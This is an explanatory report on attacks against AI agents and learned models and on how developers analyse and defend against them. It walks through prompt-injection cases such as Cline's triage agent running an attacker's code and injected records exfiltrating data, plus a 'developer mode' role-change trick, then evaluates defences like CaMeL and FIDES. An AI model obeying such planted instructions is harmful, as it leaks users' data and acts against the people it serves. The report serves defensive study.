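| SearchLeak | Varonis | A link to a Microsoft site | A request made by Bing |
| SalesBleed | Zenity | A public web form | An image address or a Slack preview |
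| ReLeak | Cato Networks | An email | Bing, a saved document or Python code |

Varonis's SearchLeak attack on Copilot needed one click. It combined a prompt injection with two ordinary software flaws, one in the code that cleans up web-page content and one in Bing, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Varonis attacked Copilot again in August 2026, using malicious links and false entries in the assistant's memory. Microsoft has patched that flaw too.

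The image trick is older than any of these. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger used it on a Bing agent. Willison wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. Itay Ravia, who led the team behind EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of that attack.

This repetition partly reflects how researchers work. The team that found EchoLeak also found ReLeak, so it already knew the product and what to look for. It moved to Cato when Cato bought Aim Security. These companies also sell security products, so they gain from publishing alarming results. Still, the vendors changed their software in response, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. After a year, the team concluded that "too little progress has been made".

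Four demonstration attacks in July 2026 fit the pattern less closely. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days, all through the same flaw. In the first attack, Manifold Security targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The assistant never checked whether the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

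This is a confused deputy attack, since the extension uses Claude's access to the mailbox. It isn't a prompt injection, because Claude carried out a task its developers had written, and the mistake was a missing check in ordinary code. The attacker first has to get an extension onto the victim's computer, which is harder than sending an email.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Ordinary internet users carried out the best-known early attack on a learned component, and they needed no technical skill. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from them. Users soon had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, so Tay hadn't learned all of them, but the attack still did harm.

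Two well-known attacks from 2019 were demonstrations. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found that Cylance, an antivirus product built on a learned model, was much more likely to rate a file as safe if it contained text from a particular computer game. Adding that text to malicious programs got most of them past the model. In the other attack, Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint's mail filter wrote its scores into the hidden headers of each message. They collected enough scores to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to find words that made a message look safer. Proofpoint's flaw received a CVE number, which is rare for a weakness in a learned model.

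Some recent real-world attempts have been fairly petty. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. The researchers presumably hoped that a reviewer would have a chatbot do the review. This was indirect prompt injection by people who stood to gain from it, though nobody showed that it had changed a decision.

In the same month, someone got unauthorised code into Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant with nearly a million installations. The code was meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in an official release, but an error kept it from running, and the company reported no damage to customers.

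In February 2026, an attack that began with prompt injection of a coding agent reached users. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had set up an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent read its title and could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that instructions in a title could make the agent run an attacker's code. That code could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline by tampering with stored files that Cline's release process also used.

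Khan published the findings on 9 February, after contacting Cline privately and getting no answer. The developers removed the agent but didn't cancel all the exposed credentials. On 17 February, somebody used one to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small, but the attacker could just as easily have installed something that stole passwords.

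Cline's agent did not need to share files with the release process. If the two had been separate, a successful injection would have disrupted the sorting of bug reports and probably little else.

Some supply-chain attacks that involve AI begin with an ordinary software flaw rather than a model. In August 2025, attackers got into the project behind Nx, a popular tool for building software, through a command injection flaw in its automated build. They then published malicious versions of Nx that searched victims' computers for passwords and keys, and prompted any AI coding assistants they found there to help with the search.

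Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were also developing tools to attack agents. Such tools would let people with little skill use methods that others had worked out. The report is evidence that criminals are interested in these attacks, but not that anyone has lost data to the tools.

### Why are so few incidents on record?

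Cline is therefore one of the few cases where a prompt injection led to a public, harmful attack. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded injection incidents to developers' hard work to prevent them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP still tells developers to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

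Better defences probably account for some of the difference, but this is hard to test with a database of incidents, which contains few of the attacks that failed. Companies' logs should show many blocked attempts if OWASP is right, and fairly few if criminals have mostly not bothered. Model developers and mail providers could publish how many attempts they block.

Poor detection would also keep the number of known attacks low. A company attacked through SalesBleed would have seen an employee ask about a lead and a browser load an image, both routine events. If the employee noticed anything, it might have been a reassuring message that Agentforce had blocked some content. There would have been no failed login or stolen password to investigate.

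However, the attacker's text stayed in the CRM, so once Zenity had described the method, Salesforce or its customers could have searched old leads for similar instructions. Microsoft could in principle do the same with old email. A statement that nobody knows of any exploitation is much stronger evidence that none occurred if it follows such a search.

Companies that discover a theft may never publish the details. Many countries require them to report leaks of personal data, but a list of deal sizes may fall outside those laws, and a public notice rarely has to explain how an attacker manipulated a model. Researchers, by contrast, publish nearly all their successful attacks. Gaps in detection and reporting can hide most thefts. As an invented example, if companies noticed one theft in ten, disclosed a fifth of those, and mentioned the injection in half of their disclosures, a hundred thefts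 would produce one public record of an injection.

Attackers may also have easier ways to get the same data. In June 2026, someone broke into Klue, a company whose market research software connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the intruder reached sales data from several of those customers, including the security companies Huntress and Tanium. The attack abused OAuth, which lets one program use another without a password. Antipov mentions a similar compromise in late 2025 of Gainsight, another company connected to many Salesforce customers.

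A thief who wanted sales data had good reason to break into Klue rather than use SalesBleed. With SalesBleed, the attacker would have had to fill in a form at each target company, wait for an employee to ask the agent about it, and hope that the model followed the instructions in the form. Breaking into Klue gave access to many companies' records at once and didn't depend on how a model responded.

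Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a broader version of this argument in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. The title refers to the calculations researchers use to find the smallest change to an input that will fool a model. Drawing on industry cases, the paper argues that real attackers generally use simple tricks instead. For example, phishing pages that got past a commercial detector had blurred or cropped company logos. The paper recommends that researchers include an attacker's costs in their threat models, and suggests that security teams have been reasonable to give more elaborate attacks low priority.

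Evidence of this kind is incomplete, because a company can study only the attacks it notices, and crude ones are probably easier to notice. The argument also applies less well to language models, because prompt injection is a simple trick that requires no calculation and often only a few sentences of plain English. If attackers choose whatever is easy, they should take up prompt injection once enough agents have access to valuable data and other routes become harder.

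The explanation that attackers have easier routes has the best direct support, because thieves took the same kind of Salesforce data by other means. Gaps in detection and reporting surely exist too, but nobody has measured how many injections they hide. The low count is decent evidence that prompt injection hasn't yet become criminals' usual way into a company. It is much weaker evidence that any particular agent is safe, since this attack hadn't reached Cline's users before someone read Khan's report, but did eight days later.

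## Why is the analysis skipped, and does anyone require it?

Many of the developers whom researchers have interviewed had never considered analysing the security of learned components, and others assumed that a colleague or the model's supplier was doing it. Some reasoned that their time was better spent on something else, which is a reasonable position because few organisations are known to have lost anything to an attack on a learned component.

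Most of the evidence comes from interviews with 15 to 28 people or organisations. Interviews are good for finding out why people do things, but samples this small are poor at showing how common each reason is. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28.) Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could have been from about 69% to 97%.

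The Microsoft researchers didn't choose the organisations at random. They included no start-ups and spoke mostly to organisations in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. These organisations probably take security more seriously than most, so the result may well have understated the problem in 2020.

### Two fields that seldom meet

Siva Kumar and colleagues spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All of the organisations considered AI security important, but only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

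Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the reasons behind this lack of knowledge. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through a freelancing site. They didn't mention security when recruiting, so people interested in it had no special reason to sign up. Nearly half of the participants didn't know about attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place.

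Participants' training helps to explain this. Compulsory security courses at work covered passwords and phishing, and nobody had come across attacks on models in an online machine-learning course. Three had studied the subject at university and could each name a threat, but none of the three could describe a defence in any detail. One participant said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields".

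People who have heard of these attacks may still confuse them with ordinary ones. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw how their product used machine learning and mark where it might be attacked. When asked about backdoors in a neural network, one participant pointed to the Python packages the model used. Malicious packages are a danger, but checking them won't reveal a backdoor in a model's weights.

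Eight of the 15 mentioned a measure that makes a model harder to attack, though they had often introduced it for another reason. One team regularly retrained its model on inputs for which the model's confidence had been low, solely to improve accuracy. A team could easily remove such a measure to save money if it doesn't know that the measure also protects the model.

These practitioners described whole products, often with several models, while research papers usually study a single model. The flaws that Evtimov and colleagues found at Microsoft suggest that the practitioners' wider view is useful.

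### Does knowing about security make people worry?

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. 82% said they knew about machine learning, about a third knew about security, and 29% knew about attacks on models. Those who knew about such attacks rated them as more relevant to their work.

The survey included an invented attack, in which training data would delete the finished model. Some respondents rated it highly relevant, but overall it scored well below the real attacks, so most seem to have thought about their answers. It is less clear whether knowledge causes concern or worried people learn more. Nine people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or didn't consider the subject relevant, so the sample probably leans towards better-informed people.

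A smaller survey found a similar pattern. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about concern) but not with a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none exists, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

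With 12 people, this is very weak evidence. The researchers ran six tests, including two about privacy. If there were no real links and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and neither security result meets the resulting threshold of 0.0083. Ten of the 12 had also worked with machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. The finding is plausible mainly because Grosse and colleagues' much larger survey is consistent with it.

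Some practitioners have good reasons for dismissing an attack. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, the most common argument against worrying about data poisoning was that no outsider could reach the training data. This argument is a simple threat model and may be correct, but it leaves out insiders. Another respondent reported that workers at a partner company, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

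The survey also suggests that attacks were fairly rare. Twenty-four respondents said that somebody had got round their AI system, but the researchers could identify only five of the cases described as attacks on a model. In two of those five, the respondents doubted that it was deliberate.

### Nobody's job

Mink and colleagues found that companies hadn't clearly assigned the job of defending a model. Security and machine-learning teams worked separately, as did teams handling different stages of the same model. Almost nobody tested a model with attacks before release, and nobody watched for attacks afterwards.

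Dividing the work this way can leave gaps even if everyone does their job well. On the image-sharing site, for example, a security engineer might check the upload form and a data scientist might check the classifier's test score, without either thinking of the report button.

Clients or managers could require the analysis, but Mink and colleagues' participants thought that their clients and managers were unlikely to know about these attacks. Only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, remembered a task that explicitly included the attacks. Even there, the participant said, the team usually had to raise the matter with clients.

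In Bieringer and colleagues' study, four of the 15 participants said that protecting the model was somebody else's responsibility, such as another team's or the client's. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack. Of the 14 participants who reported their companies' goals for machine learning, 13 included performance and six included security.

### What users complain about

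People who work alone can't leave security to a colleague. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 developers in China who build and release agents independently, only one of whom had a background in security or privacy. The interviews must date from 2025 or earlier, because recruitment ran from May to July and the paper appeared in early June 2026.

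These developers worried a lot about what their users would see. One feared that a child reading educational books might ask how to make a bomb and get an answer. Others worried about false information or copyright. But only one brought up prompt injection without being asked, and 11 didn't know about attacks such as tricking a model into a wrong prediction, even when the interviewer described them.

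Some developers had already seen an attack. One described a talking "digital human" that responded to viewers' comments. A viewer typed "developer mode", told it that it was a cat, and ordered it to meow 100 times, and it began to meow. This was harmless, but the same trick could be serious if the agent could access customers' orders.

Zhang and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat harmful content as a security risk. This seems a little harsh on someone making a children's app, where a dangerous answer may well be the most likely serious failure. Developers' main difficulty is probably that they learn about problems from users, who complain when an agent says something false or offensive but can't report a flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

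Nine of the 28 put off security and privacy work until their product had grown or faced a definite threat, and nine mentioned a lack of time, money or computing power. Waiting makes sense for some protections, since a developer with 20 users may never need to withstand a flood of traffic. But an agent with access to 20 people's mailboxes can already do serious harm, and its access is harder to take away once users rely on it.

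Ten of the developers did restrict their agents to fixed sequences of steps, mainly because models are unreliable. As at the European start-ups, this provided some unintended protection, because it leaves an attacker fewer actions to trigger.

The participants were volunteers, mostly from one social media site, so they may be more engaged than other independent developers. They described their own behaviour from memory, and their answers may not apply to companies or other countries. Still, the low priority of security fits Dai and colleagues' finding that few open-source agent projects test for prompt injection.

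### Leaving it to the vendor

Developers often expect the company that supplies a model to have made it secure. Ten of the organisations in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts were used to well-tested libraries in ordinary software, so they also assumed that machine-learning libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook had already withstood attacks on models.

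The independent developers reasoned in much the same way. Ten of the 28 thought others, such as the platform or the user, were at least partly responsible. Six had left out checks on their own servers because they assumed reputable services were secure. Yet 21 rarely read a service's documents, such as its privacy policy, before building on it. One said they would have to use the service whatever the document said.

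Relying on the vendor makes some sense. Only the vendor can train a model to resist prompt injection, and the leading vendors have made a lot of progress. But a vendor can't know that a particular agent shares files with a release process, as Cline's did, or that strangers can write to the records the agent reads. The developer makes those choices, usually without telling the vendor.

Platforms also try to pass the responsibility back to developers. Developers told Zhang and colleagues that they had to accept it when they signed the registration agreement. The dispute over LlamaIndex's SQL feature was similar. If each side expects the other to do the analysis, quite possibly neither will.

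### How many organisations check?

Larger surveys give percentages, but they cover what organisations do in much less detail. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in the 2026 one. In the 2026 survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and about a third had no process.

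The World Economic Forum collected the newer answers from 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries between 25 August and 1 October 2025, so they are more than a year old. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise of 27 points. A change in who answered could explain some of it. The newer survey included 316 chief information security officers, who would normally be responsible for such a process and might describe it generously.

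The 64% figure also doesn't show what an assessment involved or whether anyone changed or cancelled a product as a result. Sending the supplier a short questionnaire could count, and so could paying experts to attack the product for a month. The question was about AI tools in general, many of which the organisations presumably bought, so the figure reveals little about how they analyse software they build themselves.

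The latest yearly data breach study sponsored by IBM covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five of these organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026).

Without a comparison group, the 92% figure is little evidence that the missing controls caused the attacks. If 92% of the organisations without an AI incident had also lacked proper controls, the figure would be no evidence that controls help.

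IBM also reports that 40% of all organisations in the study, or about 241, used access controls on AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 21%, or about 126 organisations, had an AI incident. If 8% of these, or about 10, had proper controls, the other 231 with controls must be among the 476 without an AI incident.

| | Organisations | With access controls | Share |
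|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident | about 126 | about 10 | 8% |
| No AI incident | about 476 | about 231 | 49% |

The large difference between 8% and 49% suggests that access controls help. However, the two percentages may not measure the same thing, because one refers to "proper" controls and the other simply to controls. Organisations that have just had an incident have also had reason to look for what was missing, while the others may wrongly believe that their controls work. Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the comparison excludes those whose security kept attackers out altogether.

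Access controls, which here include multifactor authentication and role-based access, aren't a security analysis either. A company can have both without drawing up a threat model. It could also do a careful analysis and decide that its main problem is something else, such as where its training data comes from.

The previous year's study, IBM (2025), covered 600 organisations. It reported that 13% had suffered an AI incident and that 97% of those lacked access controls. The rise from 13% to 21% the following year could reflect more attacks, better detection, or more use of AI. The fall from 97% to 92% is too small to count as progress, since it means about ten affected organisations had controls instead of about two. In 2025, IBM blamed "do-it-now AI adoption" for the missing controls, which fits what developers say about speed, but a count of missing controls can't show why they are missing.

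The 2026 study does contain some evidence of attacks that never became public. It reports an average loss of $5.89 million from prompt injection incidents, although hardly any such incidents appear in public records. The average doesn't show how many incidents there were, and victims may struggle to tell which weakness let an attacker in. The most common causes of AI incidents were fairly ordinary. Compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces accounted for 27%, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%.

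Only 19% of organisations in the study said their governance and security staff coordinated their work, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. But respondents could choose several answers, and Emerging Europe points out that the other organisations may have coordinated without reporting it.

### What European law demands

The European Union has written security duties for AI into law, though the most important ones don't apply yet. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

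The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk systems include many that select job applicants or decide who can get a loan, and safety components of some products. The recruiter's system for scoring CVs would normally be high-risk, but a spam filter, a learned index or an ordinary email assistant usually wouldn't be.

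The rules for standalone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 extended the deadlines. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards to work from, without which "appropriate" security is hard to judge.

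Article 15 requires an outcome, while the duty to analyse is in Article 9, which requires providers to identify and assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. This duty covers an attack that makes a hiring system reject people unfairly. It applies less clearly to an attack that steals a company's sales figures, which harms the business but not necessarily anyone's health, safety or rights. Most providers of standalone high-risk systems will also check their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

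Vendors of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including testing their models by attacking them. These duties concern large-scale risks from the model itself and don't require the vendor to analyse every product others build with it.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring the analysis that developers skip. It applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not the product contains a model. A manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, use the assessment during design and development, document it, and keep it up to date. The manufacturer must also take care with third-party components, which makes it harder to leave security to the vendor. These duties are general, so standards and regulators will partly determine how closely a manufacturer has to examine a model.

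As adopted in 2024, the act applies in full from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. These reports go to the authorities, not directly to the public, but they could eventually show whether attacks on learned components are as rare as they seem.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can generally count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act as well, if the manufacturer's declaration shows that it reaches the required level of protection. It must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

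The most explicit requirement for threat modelling is in a voluntary standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed it from a British code of practice. The standard requires developers and operators to analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning, and to repeat the analysis when they change a system's settings. It also requires a security assessment before release. Companies have to follow the standard only if they have promised to, for example in a contract with a customer.

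| Rule | Whom it binds | From when | Analysis or outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if built into products | Outcome, with a risk analysis required by Article 9 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | 11 December 2027, with reporting since 11 September 2026 | Both |
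| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless they agree to it | Already available | Both |

Many learned components will remain outside these duties. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't generally cover free software that developers share without a commercial purpose, or online services that aren't part of a product. It also doesn't apply to an agent that a company builds only for its own staff, because the company isn't selling it. If that agent answers questions about sales records, it probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Data protection law would still require the company to secure any personal data the agent handles, but neither act would require it to ask what a stranger could make the agent do.

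## What does a security analysis look like, and does it help?

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle refund requests. Customers write in through a form on its website or by email. The software puts each message into a prompt with the shop's instructions and sends it to a language model, which has tools to search the customer database, ask a courier company where a parcel is, draft a refund, and send a reply. Refunds of up to £50 go through automatically. An employee approves larger ones on a web page that shows the customer's message and the model's draft.

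The model comes from an outside vendor, and the courier runs the parcel tool. Every month, the shop trains the model further on replies that customers rated helpful. The shop is invented, but testers have found weaknesses like most of those below in real products.

### Assets, attackers and trust boundaries

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends listing what a team wants to protect before considering attacks. The shop wants to protect its money, its customers' personal data, and its reputation, since the replies go out under its name. It also needs the service to keep working if somebody floods it with messages.

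Microsoft also suggests asking "What actions should this system never take?" The shop decides that the assistant must never refund more than the customer paid, send money to a different card, or show one customer another's data. Rules like these are useful because ordinary code can enforce them.

The team then lists who might attack, and what each attacker can write and observe.

| Attacker | Can write | Can observe |
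|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Messages, ratings, and the name and delivery note on their own account | Replies and refunds |
| Stranger who forges a customer's email address | Emails that seem to come from that customer | Nothing, unless the assistant sends data elsewhere |
| Someone who has broken into the courier | Parcel information and the tool's description | Which parcels the assistant asks about |
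| Model vendor | The model itself | Every prompt, if the vendor runs the model |
| Dishonest employee | Account notes and refund decisions | Customer records |

The dishonest customer is by far the most likely attacker, because people tried to get undeserved refunds from human staff too. The vendor could do more damage but has much less reason to.

The message form is an obvious trust boundary. The delivery note is easier to miss because it sits in the shop's own database, even though a customer wrote it. In SalesBleed, the attacker's text also reached the agent through a record the company already held. The model's output crosses another boundary when it reaches the refund tool, and so does a rating when the shop adds the rated reply to its training data. The employee's approval page is also a boundary, because the browser displaying the model's draft might load an image from an attacker's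 server.

### Looking for threats

Published lists of risks can help a team work out what might go wrong. McGraw and colleagues, at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, grouped 78 risks by the nine parts of a generic system, such as the datasets, the inputs and the model. A team matches its system to these parts, then considers the risks listed under each. Their example is Google's translation system, where the raw data includes Wikipedia and news articles and the inputs are sentences to translate.

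One of the 78 risks is a loop in which a model's outputs later become its inputs. The refund assistant has this loop because the shop trains the model on the assistant's past replies. If customers rate generous replies highly, the model may become more generous every month, even if nobody intends an attack. But the nine parts only cover the system up to the model's outputs, so the team has to add the assistant's tools to the analysis.

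*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) provides questions for Microsoft's design reviews, partly so that security engineers and data scientists can discuss threats without learning each other's jobs. One question is "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" The shop's answer is yes, because it trains on user ratings. Another is how the team would know if someone had tampered with its data, and the shop has no good answer.

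*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a report from the security firm NCC Group, recommends a third method, which is to treat the language model itself as a potential attacker and deny it access to anything an attacker shouldn't have. This is useful even though the model nearly always behaves well, because the team doesn't have to guess every wording that might fool it. The team can instead ask what would happen if the model did the worst thing its tools allow.

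These are the main threats the team finds:

| Part | Threat | Consequence | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A message tells the model to refund items the customer never bought | The shop loses money | The model that reads messages has no tools |
| Inputs | A stranger forges a customer's email address | The assistant acts on the wrong person's request | Refund requests require the customer to log in |
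| Inputs | Somebody sends thousands of long messages | High bills and slow service | Limit the length and number of messages |
| Outputs | A draft contains an image address with customer data in it | An attacker receives the data | Plain text only, with links only to the shop's own pages |
| Outputs | The model drafts a refund for the wrong amount | The shop overpays | Ordinary code works out the amount |
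| Permissions | The search tool can read every account | One customer sees another's address | Code looks up only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Training data | Dishonest customers rate generous replies as helpful | Later versions give more money away | Stop training on ratings |
| Imported parts | The courier's tool description changes to include instructions | The model follows them | Ordinary code fetches the parcel's status |
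| Imported parts | The vendor replaces the model with a new version | Behaviour changes without warning | Choose a fixed version and repeat the tests before changing it |

The team drops training on ratings because it can't reliably tell honest ratings from dishonest ones, and the benefit was small. Microsoft similarly advises teams to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, instead of accepting the risk.

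### The new design

In the new design, a first model reads the message but has no tools. It receives a numbered list of the customer's recent purchases and can return only an item from that list and a reason, such as "damaged", "late" or "other". Ordinary code then decides what to do:

```
amount = price_paid(item)
if item.customer != logged_in_customer: refuse
if already_refunded(item): refuse
if reason == "other": ask an employee
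if amount > 50: ask an employee
if refunded_today() + amount > 1000: ask an employee
refund(amount, item.original_card)
```

The program stops as soon as it rejects a request or refers it to an employee. A second model writes the reply using only the item, the reason and the decision. This model doesn't receive the customer's message, so it can't follow any instructions the message contains. Code removes images and outside links before anyone sees the reply.

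A customer might still write a message that fools the first model into choosing the wrong item or reason, but the attack couldn't make the shop refund someone else's purchase or refund the same one twice. Even if attackers controlled everything the first model returned, the shop could lose at most £1,000 a day before an employee had to approve further refunds. On a busy day, honest customers would also have to wait for approval once refunds reached that limit.

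To check that the rules hold, a tester can replace the first model with a short program that always returns the most harmful answer, such as an item from another customer's order. This test gives the same result every time, and the team doesn't have to repeat it whenever the vendor releases a new model.

The new design doesn't stop customers from lying. A customer who falsely reports a broken £20 bowl will probably get £20. As in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example, the model can't distinguish this claim from an honest one. The shop could ask for a photograph or the broken pieces, but it decides to accept the loss on cheap items.

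The new assistant is also less useful. If a customer offered to keep a chipped bowl for half the price, the first design could have agreed, but the new one has to pass the message to an employee.

### Six ways to separate instructions from data

The shop could draw on published work for this design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

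| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Make it pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about that document |
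| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action taken before the removal |

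Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. For the chatbot, they consider the action selector and context minimisation, which the refund assistant also uses. They also consider a separate model that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, but an attacker could get past it by combining a relevant question with an irrelevant one in one message.

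The choice of pattern depends on who writes the request. The plan-then-execute pattern treats the user's request as trusted and everything the model reads later as untrusted. This works when an employee asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, because an injection in the calendar can change the text of the email but not the recipient. It doesn't work if the shop treats the customer's message as the request, because the attacker would then write the plan. The team might miss this if it hasn't listed its attackers.

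Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss how much less useful each design pattern makes a system, but they don't measure it. Other researchers have built systems on some of these patterns and measured how many attacks those systems stop and how many tasks they can no longer complete.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM pattern with generated code. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The program stores the results in variables that the planning model never reads.

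This protects the choice of tools, but an injection could still change a value, such as an email's recipient address. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value. The labels record where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the developer's rules. A rule might forbid sending a private document to anyone not already allowed to read it.

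Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested it on five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They used groups of agents in which a central agent passes work to specialised ones, and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent. The largest drop was for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

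CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, the share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. Stronger models are probably better at writing a complete plan before seeing any data.

None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On this evidence alone, adding CaMeL to that model would reduce the number of tasks it completes without preventing any attacks. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and CaMeL's protection is most valuable against attacks that haven't been written yet.

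The remaining 0.2% of attacks exploited a gap between agents. In a demonstration, the user asked the central agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. The central agent put the summary into its request to a notification agent. Although each agent was running CaMeL correctly, the notification agent treated the whole request, including the attacker's text, as coming from its user, so it planned both the Slack message and the email.

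Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does. After that, no attacks succeeded, but the share of professional tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Information-flow control

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which also labels data but lets the agent adapt its plan. FIDES keeps an untrusted email in a variable and uses a second model, which has no tools, to answer questions about it, so that one email doesn't restrict everything the agent does next.

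For example, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The second model first outputs only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether there is a meeting request. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The refund assistant's list of reasons provides the same kind of protection.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes 97 ordinary tasks in four settings and attacks on those tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column shows the number of attacks that succeeded in separate tests.

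| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
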